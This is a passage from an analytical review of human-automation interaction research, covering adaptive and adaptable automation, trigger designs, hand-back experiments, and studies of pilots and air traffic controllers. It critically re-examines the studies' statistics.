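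Other researchers wanted to draw the boundaries of automation failure differently. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke placed failures within a larger system of many people and machines. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) proposed four classes based on how humans and automation interact. Skraaning and Jamieson had the narrower aim of giving experimenters realistic failures to stage in a simulator. Such failures are rare in research, and when Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of road vehicles, they found only two with a systemic failure.

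Nobody has yet shown that operators respond differently to the different categories, but the Halden researchers have begun to study this. A programme from IFE (2024), the institute that runs the laboratory, lists a talk on their second experiment on systemic failures at a meeting in May 2025.

### Are scales of automation any use to designers?

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt both the lumberjack effect and the scales on which it depends. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a 2018 journal issue on the subject, opened by David Kaber, who ran the box-clearing experiments with Endsley. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels of automation had given inconsistent results, but thought the levels were handy and the best guidance researchers could offer designers. Kaber hoped that more detailed models would predict performance better.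 The adoption of standard levels for driving automation seemed to show that the idea was useful in practice.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned how useful a model can be if it predicts poorly. They argued that designers should not keep a weak theory just because nobody has a replacement. They also criticized the levels of driving automation because the standard leaves out automated emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which also control the car's motion.

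They also gave examples from practice. Several airlines had written policies that ranked cockpit automation in fixed levels. Pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and other features in ways that don't fit a single ranking, so those airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker who had spent several meetings reviewing levels of automation asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

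Jamieson and Skraaning ran into the same difficulty when they reanalyzed a 1998 Halden experiment. Experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the automatic devices did. They counted the devices' actions, added up how long the devices were active, and subtracted the operators' manual work. They could get almost any ranking of the scenarios, depending on the formula they used.

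This objection is strong against ranking whole plants or cockpits on one scale, but much weaker against ranking versions of a single tool that take over progressively more of the same task. Jamieson and Skraaning use such a ranking themselves when they report that awareness rose with the degree of automation. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off model along these lines, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can help designers.

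The difficulty affects both views of human control, since each needs some way to tell when autonomy has increased.

### Testing experts properly

If the lumberjack effect really was absent at Halden, the crews' expertise is only one possible reason. They also had colleagues to consult, written procedures to follow and a task unlike those in most student experiments, and any of these might have protected them. The study is a good reason not to apply results from students directly to a control room, but it can't show that training removes the trade-off.

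There is little evidence from other experts. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested 20 air traffic controllers with an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. The controllers tended to do better manually than with an unreliable aid, but the difference was not significant (p = .14). Jamieson and Skraaning's table records this difference as zero, following the meta-analysis in treating nonsignificant differences as ties.

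A better experiment would vary expertise and the degree of automation separately, and measure routine work as well as failures. Researchers would ask operators about the plant's current state during the scenario. They would also stage several kinds of failure, including wrong advice from the automation, and analyse each crew's first failure separately. At Halden, a relief valve stuck in every scenario, so crews had reason to expect trouble after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that many crews still didn't find or reuse the block-valve solution. That shows the task remained difficult, but it doesn't show that the later failures surprised the crews.

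The main obstacle is finding enough crews. An experiment comparing two conditions needs about 34 crews, each working in both, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project* lists one licensed crew in the Halden simulator studies in 2022 and seven in 2023. At that rate, recruiting enough crews for one experiment would take more than eight years.

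The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has found an approach that relies less on licensed crews. Its researchers ran three large experiments in which novices performed common control-room tasks, then checked the findings on formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. Automation could be studied the same way. Experiments with large groups of novices would show which failures and designs matter most, and studies with the few available crews could then concentrate on those.

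## Automation that changes level by itself

In most of the experiments so far, the level of automation stayed the same until something failed. With adaptive automation, software might monitor the engine gauges for half an hour, give the task to the pilot for ten minutes and then take it back. The software would still do most of the monitoring on a long flight, but the pilot would never be away from the gauges long enough to lose track of what they show.

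An adaptive system can also take work away from an overloaded pilot. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* treats having too little work as equally dangerous, because people's attention slips. For years the case for adaptive automation rested on theory and anecdote. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, collected some of the first experiments, which the US Navy supported in the hope of reducing fighter pilots' workload.

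### Triggers, rules and changes

An adaptive system needs a trigger, a rule for when the trigger counts, and a change in who does the task. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists four basic triggers, which designers can also combine.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An event | A hostile aircraft appears, and software activates the defences | Designers have to foresee the event, and the system ignores how well the pilot is coping |
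| The operator's performance | The operator misses several changes on a map, and software takes over another task | The system reacts only after performance has dropped |
| A bodily signal | The operator's heart rate rises, and software takes over a task | The signal may be a poor guide to workload |
| A model of the operator | Monitoring usually gets worse after a long automated stretch, so software hands the task back at a set time | Every operator gets the same treatment |

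The rule is often a threshold, such as noticing fewer than half of the changes on a map. If an operator's performance stays near the threshold, a sensitive rule will keep switching the task between the operator and the machine. Preliminary results in Morrison's collection suggest that people perform worse when these switches are more frequent.

The change can cover all or part of a task. It can also alter the task's form, for instance by replacing hand controls with voice commands. A trigger that works with one kind of change may fail with another. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but a heart-rate trigger combined with a partial change to the task led to more than twice as many errors as the other combinations. The kind of automation also matters, since in *What to Automate* adapting the level lowered workload when the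 automation gave auditory alerts and raised it when the automation did the driving.

### Ten minutes back at the gauges

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) is the best-known test of handing work back to people. In three 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation, participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the engines. The software missed some engine malfunctions, and participants had to catch them.

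In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and then the software resumed it. This trigger is model-based because it rests on the assumption that everyone's monitoring will be poor by then. In a second group, participants got the task back only if their own detection rate had fallen below a set criterion. The comparison groups never got the task back.

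An early report of this work in Morrison's collection gives the detection rates for 18 people, none of them pilots. During the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught only about 35% of the malfunctions that the software missed. After the ten manual minutes, the two groups that had received the task caught about 62%, while the third group, which had not, stayed at roughly 30%. In a separate experiment, people who did the engine task by hand throughout caught about 75%. Ten minutes of manual work therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between constant automation and constant manual control.

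Experienced pilots showed the same pattern. The eight pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions by hand and about 55% when the software did the monitoring, and a period of manual work also improved their detection. Experience seems to have reduced the loss without removing it, but eight pilots are too few to say by how much.

The benefit faded over the following blocks. In another experiment, participants got the engine task back twice, with 20 minutes of automation in between, and their detection rate stayed higher than it had been before the first manual period. A designer who wanted a lasting effect would therefore have to keep scheduling manual periods, and would have to schedule them more often to maintain a higher detection rate.

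The two triggers worked about equally well, but the experiment barely tested whether tailoring the hand-back to the individual helps. The criterion was a detection rate of 57% and the average was about 35%, so most people in the performance-based group must have fallen short and received the same ten-minute hand-back as everyone in the other group.

It is also unclear why the hand-back worked. Doing the task may have renewed people's understanding of the engines, as the involvement explanation predicts, or it may just have shown them how often engines malfunction and how many malfunctions the software had missed. Another experiment in the collection supports the second, simpler explanation, because people monitored an automated system better when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant, even though they never did the task themselves. If people keep watching because they distrust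 the system, a designer could get the benefit by staging occasional failures instead of handing the task back.

*Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (Stader, Leavens and colleagues, 2013) tested the hand-back again with 60 participants. Mouloua, one of the 1996 researchers, also worked on this study. It compared the original simulation software, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), with its successor, MATB-II, on cathode-ray monitors and on flat screens. Four groups got the engine task back halfway through, and a fifth, which used MATB on a cathode-ray monitor, did not.

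The hand-back had no significant effect, but monitoring differed significantly between the two versions of the software. Only one of the four hand-back groups had the same software and monitor as the fifth group, and each group had 12 people if they were equal in size. Groups that small would reliably reveal only a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, though a doubling of the detection rate could easily be that large. So the result doesn't rule out a benefit from hand-backs, but it makes the original figures look too good and suggests that details of the display can matter more than a ten-minute hand-back.

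### What the machine does, and for how long

A hand-back changes how much of the time a task is automated, but doesn't determine what the machine should do while it has the task. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied both the level of automation and the share of time it was on. Participants did a control task at low, intermediate or high levels of automation, which were switched on for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and monitored a gauge as a secondary task. Kaber and Endsley compared these conditions with fully manual and fully automated control. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation that apparently describes the same experiment, reports 30 participants.

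Performance in the control task and situation awareness depended mainly on the level of automation. People performed best at a low level and were most aware at intermediate levels, but the extra awareness did not improve their performance or reduce their workload. The share of time spent under automation mainly affected how heavy the workload felt and how well people monitored the gauge. The more of the control task the machine did, the better they monitored the gauge, presumably because they had attention to spare.

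According to the dissertation, the share of time people did the task themselves made little difference to their awareness, which depended instead on which parts of the job the machine did when it was on. This doesn't fit well with the idea behind handing work back. If regular manual periods protect awareness, people who did the task for 80% of the time should have been clearly more aware than people who did it for 40%. With 30 people spread over so many combinations, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of time, but it offers no support for one.

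The results for gauge monitoring pointed the opposite way, towards longer stretches of automation. A designer also couldn't just combine the best level with the best schedule, because the low level that gave the best performance overall was not the best level when the automated share was longest, which was the best schedule overall.

Kaber and Endsley scheduled the changes in automation in advance, regardless of how participants were doing. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005) made the changes depend on performance. Eight people directed simulated aircraft while monitoring a gauge. The experiment treated neglect of the gauge as a sign of high workload, so the software switched on help with the air traffic when monitoring lapsed and switched it off when monitoring recovered. Depending on the trial, the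 software gathered information, analysed it, recommended decisions or took over aircraft near the airport.

Perry and colleagues froze the simulation and asked SAGAT questions about the aircraft that mattered most at that moment. People perceived the situation best when the software helped only to gather information. They did better than under manual control, so some automation improved awareness of the task it assisted. But within the adaptive trials, people understood the traffic somewhat better during manual periods than during automated ones (p = .062), a result that comes from eight people and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

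After switching back to manual control, people also landed fewer aircraft if the automation had been recommending decisions or taking over aircraft than if it had been gathering or analysing information. This matches the critical boundary proposed in the meta-analysis of fixed automation. Perry and colleagues suggest that people needed time to drop the habits they had formed with the decision aid. But the decision aid also stayed on longer than the others, which would have shortened the manual periods and could explain the lower count for that aid.

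### Help for an overloaded operator

The 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues used adaptive automation to take work away from the operator. Sixteen young adults supervised an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle on simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets that the aircraft found, rerouted the ground vehicle around obstacles, listened for their call sign on the radio and answered questions about the mission. They also had to press a key whenever an icon moved on the map, a change people often miss when their workload is high.

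Each participant worked under three conditions. In the manual condition, they had no help. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through each mission. In the adaptive condition, the software counted how many of the first four icon movements the participant had noticed, and took over target identification only if it was fewer than half.

| Second half of the mission | Manual | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
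|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Overall workload rating for the mission, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both the static and the adaptive aid roughly doubled awareness compared with manual work. People noticed more icon movements and had a lower workload with the adaptive aid than with the static one, but its small advantage on the questions was not statistically significant. Detection of icon movements rose from 42.9% with the static aid to 57.8% with the adaptive aid, a gain of about 35%, although the results section reports 54%.

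That gain probably didn't come from giving help only to the people who needed it. On the missions with a heavier radio task, every participant fell below the threshold, so the adaptive aid came on for everybody halfway through, just as the static aid did. On the easier missions, it stayed off for three participants the first time and one the second. The 16 participants each flew four missions in the adaptive condition, and in 60 of those 64 missions they received the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. Excluding the participants who didn't get the aid didn't change the results. Participants had heard only that the software might come on, so expectations don't obviously explain the gain either. It may be due to chance or to some difference between the conditions that nobody recorded.

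Parasuraman and colleagues also report that the aid evened out performance. On the easier missions, the 13 participants who got it caught up with the three who had done well enough to go without. They would have caught up somewhat even without the aid. The software sorted people by their score on four icon movements, and people who score badly on so few tend to do better the next time, because their low score was partly bad luck.

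The experiment shows that automation can raise people's awareness of the wider mission when they are overloaded, whereas the trade-off view predicts that it would lower it. This benefit came mostly from having any aid at all, static or adaptive. The experiment did not include failures of the target recognition, so it couldn't show whether participants would have spotted a wrong identification or coped if the aid had disappeared.

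### Thirty-five studies pooled

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies published since 2000. The results use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples:

g ≈ (average with adaptation − average without) / standard deviation

Johnson reversed the sign for workload, so that a positive number is always an improvement.

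| Outcome | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and failure management, including awareness | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.30 means that the average person with the adaptive system did better than about 62% of people without it. These gains are useful if they are real. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments on fixed levels found average losses in awareness and return-to-manual performance, and Johnson concludes that adaptation reduces this trade-off.

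The numbers don't support that conclusion, because the comparison condition could be either fixed automation or no automation. In the unmanned-vehicle experiment, the adaptive aid raised correct answers to the awareness questions by 36 percentage points over manual work, but by only 7 over the static aid. Only the 7-point gain measures the effect of adaptation. An average that mixes the two kinds of comparison counts benefits of automation in general as benefits of adaptation.

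Johnson also grouped systems in which the operator starts the change with those in which the machine does, so the estimates are not specific to adaptive automation in the narrow sense, where the machine starts it. The safety measure also combines awareness with spotting critical events and recovering from failures, so it could rise if people got better at noticing alarms but understood the system less.

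The estimates are also hard to check. Johnson describes how the analysis would measure disagreement between studies but does not report the results, so some designs could have done harm despite the average gain of 0.30. Johnson does not list the 35 studies. The three confidence intervals have the same width, which is odd because a different number of studies measured each outcome. The reference list gives Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment the title of their 1999 article.

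The same caution applies to Johnson's ranking of triggers. Johnson reports the largest gains from triggers based on the operator's state, such as workload, and the smallest from those based on performance, but gives no figures, and the heart-rate result above shows that a bodily signal can also go badly wrong. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* claims that adaptive automation maintains skills, but Johnson found no study that had measured long-term retention.

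### Lasting control or taking turns?

People catch more malfunctions while they do the monitoring themselves, so any schedule with manual periods will raise average control over a session. But control and automation are then high at different times. For a system to have much of both at once, the operator's control has to stay higher after the machine has taken the task back.

The figures from the hand-back experiment allow a rough test. Over the last 50 minutes, participants had the engine task for 10 minutes and the software had it for 40. If they detected 75% of malfunctions by hand and went straight back to 35% under automation, their average would be

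(1 × 75 + 4 × 35) / 5 = 43%

With the reported 62% in the automated blocks, the average is

(1 × 75 + 4 × 62) / 5 ≈ 65%

Most of the improvement therefore came while the software was doing the task. The 75% figure comes from a different group of people, but any plausible value for the manual block would lead to much the same conclusion.

If that carry-over is real, it counts against the strict one-dimensional view. The software was just as autonomous before and after the period of manual control, yet people caught far more of its failures afterwards. They still caught fewer than people working by hand, so this design feature seems to have reduced the trade-off without removing it. The drop from 75% to 62% is small for a machine that still did the task for eight ninths of the experiment, and many designers would accept it.

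The evidence for the carry-over comes from one line of experiments with small groups, and the larger attempt to repeat it found nothing significant. The other evidence looks more like people and software alternating control. In the air traffic experiment, people's understanding seemed to drop as soon as the software took over. In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, awareness hardly depended on how the time was divided between manual and automated control. In the unmanned-vehicle experiment, by contrast, the aid stayed on to the end once it came on. This is the best evidence here that people can have more automation and more awareness at the same moment, but it covers only people who had too much to do and an aid that never failed.

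A person who notices a failure must also take over the task. In another of the early Navy experiments, 24 people alternated between ten minutes of manual work and ten minutes with one task automated, and they did as well on returning to manual control as they had before. But they repeated this pattern over four sessions and could anticipate each return, unlike a pilot whose automation fails without warning in bad weather. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) examined for the US Army how the handoff affects workload, awareness and trust.

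The timing of a hand-back matters too. Ten minutes of engine monitoring may keep a pilot alert in cruise but dangerously distract them on approach. A rule that counts missed malfunctions would treat both situations alike.

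## Who should trigger the change, the machine or the operator

Operators who decide when automation takes over can refuse it at a bad moment, and they are unlikely to be surprised by a change they made themselves. But deciding takes effort, often when they have the least to spare. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a literature review for the US Army (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), warns that choosing the level of automation gives overtaxed pilots one more task.

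Researchers can offer people much the same automation and vary whether the operator or the machine switches it on. The groups then differ mainly in authority, so researchers can test whether having authority also helps people stay aware and catch failures.

### A brain signal against a button

*Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments with a simple flight simulation. In the first, the computer switched a tracking task between manual and automatic based on the electrical activity of the student's brain. In the second, students switched it themselves with a button. Students using the brain-triggered version were more aware of gauge settings and had a lower workload.

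*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, a manuscript of the same study by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, describes the set-up. Each experiment had 40 students, and the researchers analysed data from 36 of them. The students used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while managing fuel and watching a set of gauges. Software normally corrected any gauge that strayed, but the students had to catch the times it failed.

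The brain-triggered system calculated an engagement index from the strength of the signal in three frequency bands, called alpha, beta and theta:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

A student with half as much beta as alpha and theta combined would have an engagement index of 10. The software calculated the index over the last 20 seconds, updated it every two seconds, and compared it with the student's own average during practice. To keep engagement steady, it took over the tracking when the index rose and returned it to the student when the index fell.

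In each experiment, half the students had no influence over the switching. The researchers "yoked" each of them to a student who did, so that both got the same changes in automation at the same times. The yoked students show how the automation affects people when neither their brain signals nor their decisions control it.

| | Brain-triggered | Yoked to brain-triggered | Button | Yoked to button |
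|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating, 0 to 100 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| Gauge readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Automation failures caught | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Fuel error (lower is better) | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |

Students with the button rated their workload 13 points higher than their yoked partners did, and they managed the fuel worse. Both groups had the same automation at the same moments, so the extra workload must have come from having the button and deciding when to use it. This is the clearest evidence that giving operators authority over automation can increase their workload and worsen their performance.

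The design of the button probably made switching take more effort than it had to. Each press automated the tracking for only ten seconds, after which the student had to take the joystick again or press once more. The researchers chose ten seconds because automated spells averaged that long in the first experiment, where switching took no effort. Most students automated the tracking only about 7% of the time, although some reached 40%. Those who pressed more often tracked worse and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the effort of switching, but students who were already struggling would also have had more reason to press.

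The comparison between the brain-triggered system and the button is weaker because they were tested in separate experiments with different students. The 15-point difference in workload is also little evidence that the brain signal helped. Students yoked to the button users rated their workload at 60.5, almost as low as the brain-triggered group, although neither their choices nor their brain signals affected the switching. The brain-triggered group seems to have reported a lower workload mainly because it had no button to manage.

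Students whose brain signals controlled the switching also did not differ significantly from their yoked partners in tracking, fuel management, catching failures or workload. Freeman and colleagues had earlier found better tracking with a brain-triggered system, but they compared it with a version designed to push engagement to extremes, which any sensible trigger should outperform.

The advantage in awareness is uncertain too. In the manuscript, the brain-triggered and button groups differ significantly only in workload, and the gap in recalled gauge readings is four percentage points. The students yoked to the button users recalled more than either group. The published version reports a significant advantage in awareness for the brain-triggered system, but the test covered only perception. After the screen went blank, students gave the current readings of five instruments, which doesn't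 show whether they understood the readings.

The brain signal may have helped students who readily rely on automated devices, as measured by a questionnaire before the first experiment. Students who scored high recalled fewer readings overall, and they did particularly badly when the switching was unrelated to their own brain activity. Each of these subgroups had about nine students, so the finding needs repeating before designers apply it to cockpits.

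As for the ability to intervene, students with the button caught 89% of the automation failures and students with the brain-triggered system caught 87%. The failures were in the gauge task, which software handled throughout, so these figures don't show how well students would have coped if the automated tracking had failed.

### Four hours in a simulated plant

Other researchers gave people more time to get used to the automation. In one experiment, 36 people trained for three hours on a highly automated process-control simulation and then ran it for four hours, partly in loud noise. The automation changed after certain events for one group and when performance got worse for another, while the third group changed it themselves.

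None of the three arrangements clearly led to better performance. The people who controlled the automation themselves managed the plant more actively and felt more self-confident. People whose automation changed in response to poor performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups.

The more active management is encouraging because Endsley and Kiris thought passivity was the most likely reason operators lose awareness. It produced no clear gain in performance, though with about 12 people per group the experiment could have missed a fairly large one. The anxiety is understandable, because when software steps in after a mistake, the operator learns that they have done badly and then has to adjust to a new division of work. When the software reacts to an event in the plant instead, the change doesn't reflect on the operator's performance, so two adaptive systems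 can feel quite different to use even though the machine has the authority in both.

In a second experiment on the same kind of simulation, all 60 participants could choose how much automation to use. One group could change it whenever they liked, a second received prompts, and a third had to make a choice. All three arrangements reduced the harm from noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy. Requiring a choice worked marginally better than the other two arrangements.

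These people used their authority sensibly, taking more help when conditions got harder, while Bailey's students barely used theirs. Requiring people to choose had a slight advantage, which suggests one reason for the difference. Operators of an adaptable system have to remember to consider a change, as well as decide whether to make it. Software can prompt them to consider one and still leave the decision to them.

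### Army pilots who could refuse

Vogl and colleagues tested almost exactly this division of labour in their Army experiment. Twenty-four aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, each did four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulator. They watched warning lights, answered radio calls, tracked a moving target and kept the fuel in their tanks level, all at the same time. Software estimated their workload from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate passed an upper limit, the software picked the task whose automation would reduce the workload most.

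In the *forced* sessions, the software then took over that task and determined when to give it back, and the pilots could not overrule it. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) includes this lockout in the simulator's definition of "forced". In the *voluntary* sessions, a switch turned red to suggest automating the task or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot decided whether to make the change.

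The researchers also varied the display. In the *transparent* sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a change. In the *opaque* sessions, pilots saw only the switches. Every pilot worked with all four combinations. The simulation froze from time to time for SAGAT questions on perception, comprehension and projection (what would happen next), each scored from 0 to 1.

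| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload rating, 0 to 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score, 0 to 100 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |

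Voluntary handoffs raised comprehension from about 0.64 to 0.84, averaged over the two displays. Vogl and colleagues give the effect of the handoff on all their awareness measures together as η² = .58. This statistic is the share of the relevant variation that the handoff accounts for. With 24 pilots and two conditions to compare, it follows from the F value:

η² = F / (F + 23) = 31.75 / (31.75 + 23) = .58

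For comprehension alone, the figure is .63. These are very large effects, given that the automation and its trigger stayed the same and the only change was that the pilot could say no.

One of the comprehension questions, however, asked which tasks had been automated at any point in the previous round. Pilots who had pressed the switches themselves would naturally remember this better than pilots who had watched the software do it. Knowing which tasks are automated is important in a cockpit, and many accidents involve crews who did not know what their automation was doing. But this knowledge is narrower than understanding the aircraft's situation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

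However, perception fell significantly with voluntary handoffs, from 0.64 to about 0.56. Pilots who had to consider the software's suggestions may have had less attention left for the instruments. In Bailey's published result, too, the people who did the switching were less aware of instrument readings. The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to. Both suggest that having authority over the switching somewhat reduces attention to detail, but only the Army study also measured what people understood.

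Pilots rated their workload about the same with forced and voluntary handoffs, whereas Bailey's students rated theirs 13 points higher when they had a choice. The pilots did better on the radio task when they had the choice, averaging about 69 out of 100 compared with 44, though these scores may include calls that the software answered.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs also improved the calibration of trust, based on where pilots looked. Pilots spent about 26% of their viewing time on the fuel task while it was automated with forced handoffs, compared with 13% with voluntary ones. Their questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly. Looking less at an automated task suggests more trust, but trust is well calibrated only if it matches the machine's reliability. The researchers set the automation to score about 80% in most tasks, roughly the level of a decent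 novice, and never varied it. Pilots who checked it less may have trusted it too much, and failure to monitor the software was the problem researchers were trying to fix in the hand-back experiments.

Every session used adaptive automation, so the experiment had no comparison with fully manual work or with automation that stayed at a fixed level. It shows that pilots understood more when they could refuse a handoff, but a comprehension score of 0.84 could be better or worse than they would have achieved without automation. By the study's measure, automation also handled tasks for only 6 to 15% of the time, so the results provide little evidence about machines that do most of the work.

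The experiment changed the design, *d*, while leaving the machine's autonomy, *a*, much as it was, and one part of the capacity to intervene improved. This result is equally consistent with the two-dimensional view and with a milder trade-off between control and autonomy.

### Did the extra display help or hurt?

Shneiderman recommends continuously displaying what matters, and the Army's literature review recommended transparency, so Vogl and colleagues predicted that the transparent panel would lower workload. They report that it raised workload instead (η² = .35), and they advise designers to use opaque displays by default and offer explanations on request.

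Their averages don't fit that conclusion. The pilots' workload ratings were nearly identical with the two displays, at 61.4 for opaque and 61.0 for transparent. Only two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, differed significantly between displays, and pilots did better on both with the transparent panel. In the awareness results, Vogl and colleagues write that opaque displays improved projection, yet the average projection score was 0.63 with the transparent panel and 0.29 without it.

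The statistical method may explain this. The researchers condensed their ten workload measures into seven principal components, which are weighted combinations of the originals. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so a high score can mean more workload or less, and only a check against the original measures shows which. The reported degrees of freedom, 1 and 23, also fit a test of one combined score rather than seven at once. If that score was reversed, a reduction in workload from transparency would look like an increase. Alternatively, the table may contain a printing error.

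Comprehension was about 0.08 better with the opaque display, and the text and the averages are consistent on this result. The panel may therefore have reduced pilots' understanding, perhaps because it gave them one more thing to read. It also let them adjust how the software made its decisions, so the transparent sessions gave them slightly more authority as well as more information. One of the projection questions was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which pilots have little need to predict. The experiment is poor evidence for either hiding information from pilots or showing it to them.

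### Five seconds to say no

Designers can split the decision between the machine and the operator. CODA, a European research project, is studying this with a digital assistant for air traffic controllers. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant's three modes. In the first, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In the third, it takes the task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto. The second and third modes closely resemble levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

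The assistant chooses the mode from three things: the traffic, the controller's task load and, if sensors can estimate it reliably, the controller's mental state. It rates each as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future, and combines the two ratings:

score = weight for now × current rating + weight for later × predicted rating

The weights add up to 1. If they are equal, traffic that is medium now and likely to be high soon scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. The assistant uses the highest of the three scores and steps up to the next mode once that score has stayed above a threshold for long enough. It steps down only when the score falls to a lower threshold, which prevents constant switching. The assistant cannot enter the third mode without a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state.

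The assistant handles only routine support tasks, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code, and leaves the controller to keep aircraft apart. This boundary depends on the situation. The assistant may be suited to changing an aircraft's speed to smooth the flow of traffic, but the same change is the controller's job if it keeps two aircraft apart.

Eight expert controllers, all instructors, reviewed the idea at workshops. The prototype's veto window was five seconds, which they called "much too short". It gave them the authority to intervene but little time to use it. They suggested ten seconds or, better, fifteen, and wanted to be able to reclaim a task at any time until the assistant had started it. They also wanted to see mode changes about five minutes ahead, because they plan that far in advance.

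The controllers wanted a brief explanation when a task moved between them and the machine, and more detail only on request. This agrees with Vogl and colleagues' advice about transparency, but it is based on the opinions of a few experts rather than on measurements of what they understood.

Veyrié and colleagues did not test performance. CODA has since announced that workload, stress and fatigue improved in its final trials, and that controllers gave positive feedback on their situation awareness. Like other self-ratings, this feedback is weak evidence of awareness. *Human Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) places the system at technology readiness level 2, an early stage on a scale where level 9 is a proven working system.

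### Why having the choice helps in some studies and not in others

The effort of managing the switch explains much of the disagreement. Bailey's students had to monitor their own performance, judge when they needed help and press again every ten seconds. The Army pilots had software that monitored their workload and lit up a switch, so they only had to accept or ignore a suggestion. Understandably, only the first arrangement felt like extra work. Giving the same people both kinds of switch could confirm this explanation, but none of these experiments did.

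Expertise may also matter. The students had a 20-minute practice session, the people in the simulated plant had three or four hours of training, and the pilots had years of flying. Practised operators have more attention to spare for deciding, and are probably better at judging when they need help. People also differ within each group. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2018) points out that operators' motivation, emotions and preferences influence the results. Bailey's students ranged from hardly ever using the automation to using it for much of the session, so an average may describe few of them.

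How much operators lose by giving up the choice depends on how well the machine chooses. The Army software forecast the pilots' workload five seconds ahead from the simulation's script, which no real aircraft could do. Even so, forced handoffs left pilots understanding less. A real trigger would sometimes act at the wrong moment, so pilots would probably do worse with it.

Operators also know things that no trigger measures. Veyrié and colleagues give the example of a controller who deliberately delays an instruction to keep several ways of sequencing the traffic open. Software that counts pending tasks can treat this delay as a sign that the controller is falling behind. If it then takes over the task to reduce the controller's workload, it spoils the plan.

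Sometimes, though, the operator can't make the decision. A pilot who has lost consciousness can't accept a suggestion, and one who is badly overloaded may not notice it. Vogl and colleagues would therefore reserve forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision, with a clear reason on the display and a quick way for the crew to take control back. Pilots in their experiment had no such way to reverse a forced handoff, so it is unknown how much comprehension they would have kept with one.

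## Letting operators choose what to delegate: the Idaho process-control experiment

Bailey's students and the Army pilots could only choose whether a machine took over a task. A *delegation interface* gives operators more options, like those a manager has with an assistant. They can hand over a whole job, part of a job, or a goal with conditions attached, and they decide how detailed the instructions are and when to take the work back. This makes it a fuller form of adaptable automation. If authority over automation is enough to keep people able to intervene, operators using a delegation interface should be able to do so.

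### Handing over a job

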